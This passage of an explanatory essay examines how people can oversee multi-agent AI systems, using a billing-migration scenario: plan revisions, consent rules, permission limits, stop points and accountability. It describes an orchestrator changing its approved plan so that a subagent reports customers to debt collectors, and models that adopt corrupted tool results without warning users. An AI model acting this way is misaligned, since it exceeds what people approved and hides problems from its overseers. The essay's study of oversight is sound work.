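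The engineer could compare the agents' actions with the plan herself. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent on a screen were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks. They often avoided them by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected. But eight participants, each watching a single agent, described switching between its written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

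Checking afterwards is difficult for other reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how the record of an agent's actions helped people verify its work. The agent's built-in assumptions made verification harder, as did the users' own standards, which were subjective and changed. For example, the billing engineer who asked for no wrong invoices might realise only while reading the record that she also cares about wrong reports to debt collectors.

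She is also likely to watch less closely as the weeks pass. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed an agent's changes step by step, and that participants tended to supervise the agent less as their confidence in it grew. If the first three weeks of the migration go well, she may be paying the least attention in the week when the agents delete the old database.

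### When a revised plan needs new consent

The agents may no longer be following the plan that a person approved. Feng and colleagues distinguish systems by when the orchestrator can change a subgoal. Some systems fix all subgoals before the run. Others revise them between subagents, using each report to write the next brief, or when a set condition occurs, such as an error in running code. In Feng and colleagues' own design, a paused subagent can request a change, and the orchestrator itself decides whether to make it.

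Barring changes to the plan would keep the engineer's approval intact, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting the plan's mistakes. A study by He et al. didn't allow changes to a plan once the agent had started, so participants who discovered during the currency task that a transaction was missing couldn't add a step for it.

So the billing orchestrator needs some freedom to revise, and the engineer needs a rule for when it must ask her again. Suppose it makes three changes during the migration. It splits the late-fee subtask into two. It tells a subagent to run the whole nightly job for the comparison, because the late fees are hard to calculate separately. And it moves the switch-over from the 30th to the 23rd, because the work is ahead of schedule. Whether she hears about each change depends on the rule:

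| The orchestrator must ask again about | Splitting the late-fee subtask | Running the whole nightly job | Switching over a week early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changes to the approved text | No | No | Yes |
| Actions that are hard to undo | No | Yes, if an agent recognises the report to the agency as one | Yes, before the deletion |
| Actions outside its permissions | No | Yes, if the permissions exclude outside contact | Yes, if permission to delete starts on the 30th |

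If the orchestrator had to ask about every change, she would get a request for every small adjustment to forty briefs. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who receive too many requests may approve them without real scrutiny. The request to run the whole nightly job would look as routine as the one to split a subtask, and she would probably approve both.

If the orchestrator has to ask for approval only when the plan's text changes, the person who approves it gets few requests and can take her time over them. But the plan's meaning can change while its wording stays the same. "Run both systems every night" covers both a harmless calculation of invoices and a job that reports people to debt collectors.

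Asking for approval before actions that are hard to undo comes closer to what she cares about. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends a new confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope. Tomašev and colleagues would let the orchestrator reassign a failed subtask automatically if its effects are reversible, but a failure in irreversible, high-stakes work should end the task or go to a human. These checks depend on an agent recognising such an action. A subagent working on an invoice comparison may start the nightly job without detecting that the job contacts anyone.

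Limits on permissions don't depend on an agent's understanding. If the new system can't connect to anything outside the firm during the comparison, its first attempt to contact the agency fails, and the engineer can ask why it tried. She can set this limit on the first day without knowing about the agency, because she only has to decide that a test shouldn't contact customers or anyone else outside the firm.

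*Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes several such limits. A permission can apply only under certain conditions, expire on a set date, be passed down only a fixed number of levels, or require the consent of several people. The firm could allow the deletion only after the first real invoices have gone out and two people have agreed. If the orchestrator then moved the switch-over forward, the old database would still be there.

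*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes limiting agents' permissions through delegated credentials, acknowledges that these limits don't bind a subagent started outside the official system, because it holds no such credential. Systems that check credentials would reject its requests, but the firm's old billing software may not check.

All of these rules work better if the orchestrator notices when its plan is no longer sound, but it may not. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models corrupted results from web searches, a code-running tool and a subagent. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the corrupted results from each source, and they rarely warned the user about a conflict, even when their reasoning included doubts about the result. Subagents' reports are also often incomplete, so the orchestrator can continue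 with the approved plan simply because it has mistaken a bad result for a good one.

### Whether she can stop them in time

When something goes wrong, how much harm the engineer can prevent by stopping the agents depends on how soon she finds out. Suppose the new system wrongly reports ten customers a night. If she finds out the next morning, ten people have been affected. After a week it is 70, and if she waits for the milestone at the end of the month, it is 300. Stopping the agents prevents further reports but doesn't withdraw those the agency already has. The deletion leaves her even less time, because it may be over in minutes and she will probably be asleep.

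For actions like these, the agents have to wait for her consent. A stop button is much more useful for work that the firm can undo. If a subagent spends a day rewriting the wrong part of the code, she can stop it the next morning and lose only that day.

Waiting for consent doesn't always slow the work down, because an error that nobody catches early can spoil everything built on it. In a controlled experiment with 48 participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The experiment measured speed and preference in tasks where the user was present, so it doesn't show whether checks prevent harm when agents run overnight. Still, it suggests that a few well-placed checks could save more time than they take.

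Counting on the orchestrator to stop by itself would be unwise. Zhang divides what an orchestrator can learn into five decisions, including when to start subagents and when to stop. As of May 2026, none of the work in his survey explicitly used reinforcement learning to train the decision to stop. An orchestrator may still stop sensibly because of its instructions or general training, but there is little reason to assume it learned to stop as well as it learned to delegate.

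The engineer can at least ask for safe stopping points in the plan, so that a halt doesn't leave the customer records half moved. In the billing plan, the end of each nightly comparison is a safe point. On the night of the 30th, there is no safe point after the deletion begins, and the lack of one might also have helped her notice that the deletion comes too early.

### Who answers for the agents

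Suppose the customers who had already paid complain about being reported. The engineer approved the plan, the orchestrator ordered the full nightly job, a subagent ran it, and the code reported them.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that each party in such a chain should be responsible to the one that delegated to it. If A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, B answers to A for all of it, including C's part. If C's work causes a loss, A holds B responsible, and B can hold C responsible. Because A usually can't watch C directly, B has to check C's work and give A a signed account of it, and A has to make sure that B is competent to check. B may give C only the permissions that C's part of the work requires, so authority shrinks with each delegation.

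In a long chain, the person at the top can't be expected to audit everyone below, so the proposal adds "liability firebreaks". These are points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human to renew its authority.

Tomašev and colleagues haven't tested this, and much of it assumes a market in which different companies supply the agents. An agent can't pay damages, so a company has to accept liability for it. The billing firm runs its orchestrator and subagents itself, perhaps all on the same model, so there is no separate supplier to accept liability for each subagent. For this firm, the useful part of a firebreak is the halt. A halt before any agent contacts an outsider would have brought the agency to the engineer's attention. Signed accounts would have helped less, since the subagent could honestly certify that all the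 invoices matched.

A record of approvals makes it easier to assign blame, whether or not anyone exercised judgment. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a system that records each approval under the approver's name, even if they evaluated nothing, just as the law holds people to documents they sign unread. That seems fair for the deletion, because the engineer had it in front of her and could have moved it back a month with one edit.

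It seems much less fair to blame the engineer for the false reports to the debt collector. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little real control over a system takes the blame when it fails. If the firm keeps only the approved plan, the engineer's name is the only one attached to the nightly runs. If it also keeps the briefs and the permissions, it can trace the false reports to the brief that ordered the full job and to whoever allowed a test system to contact a debt collector.
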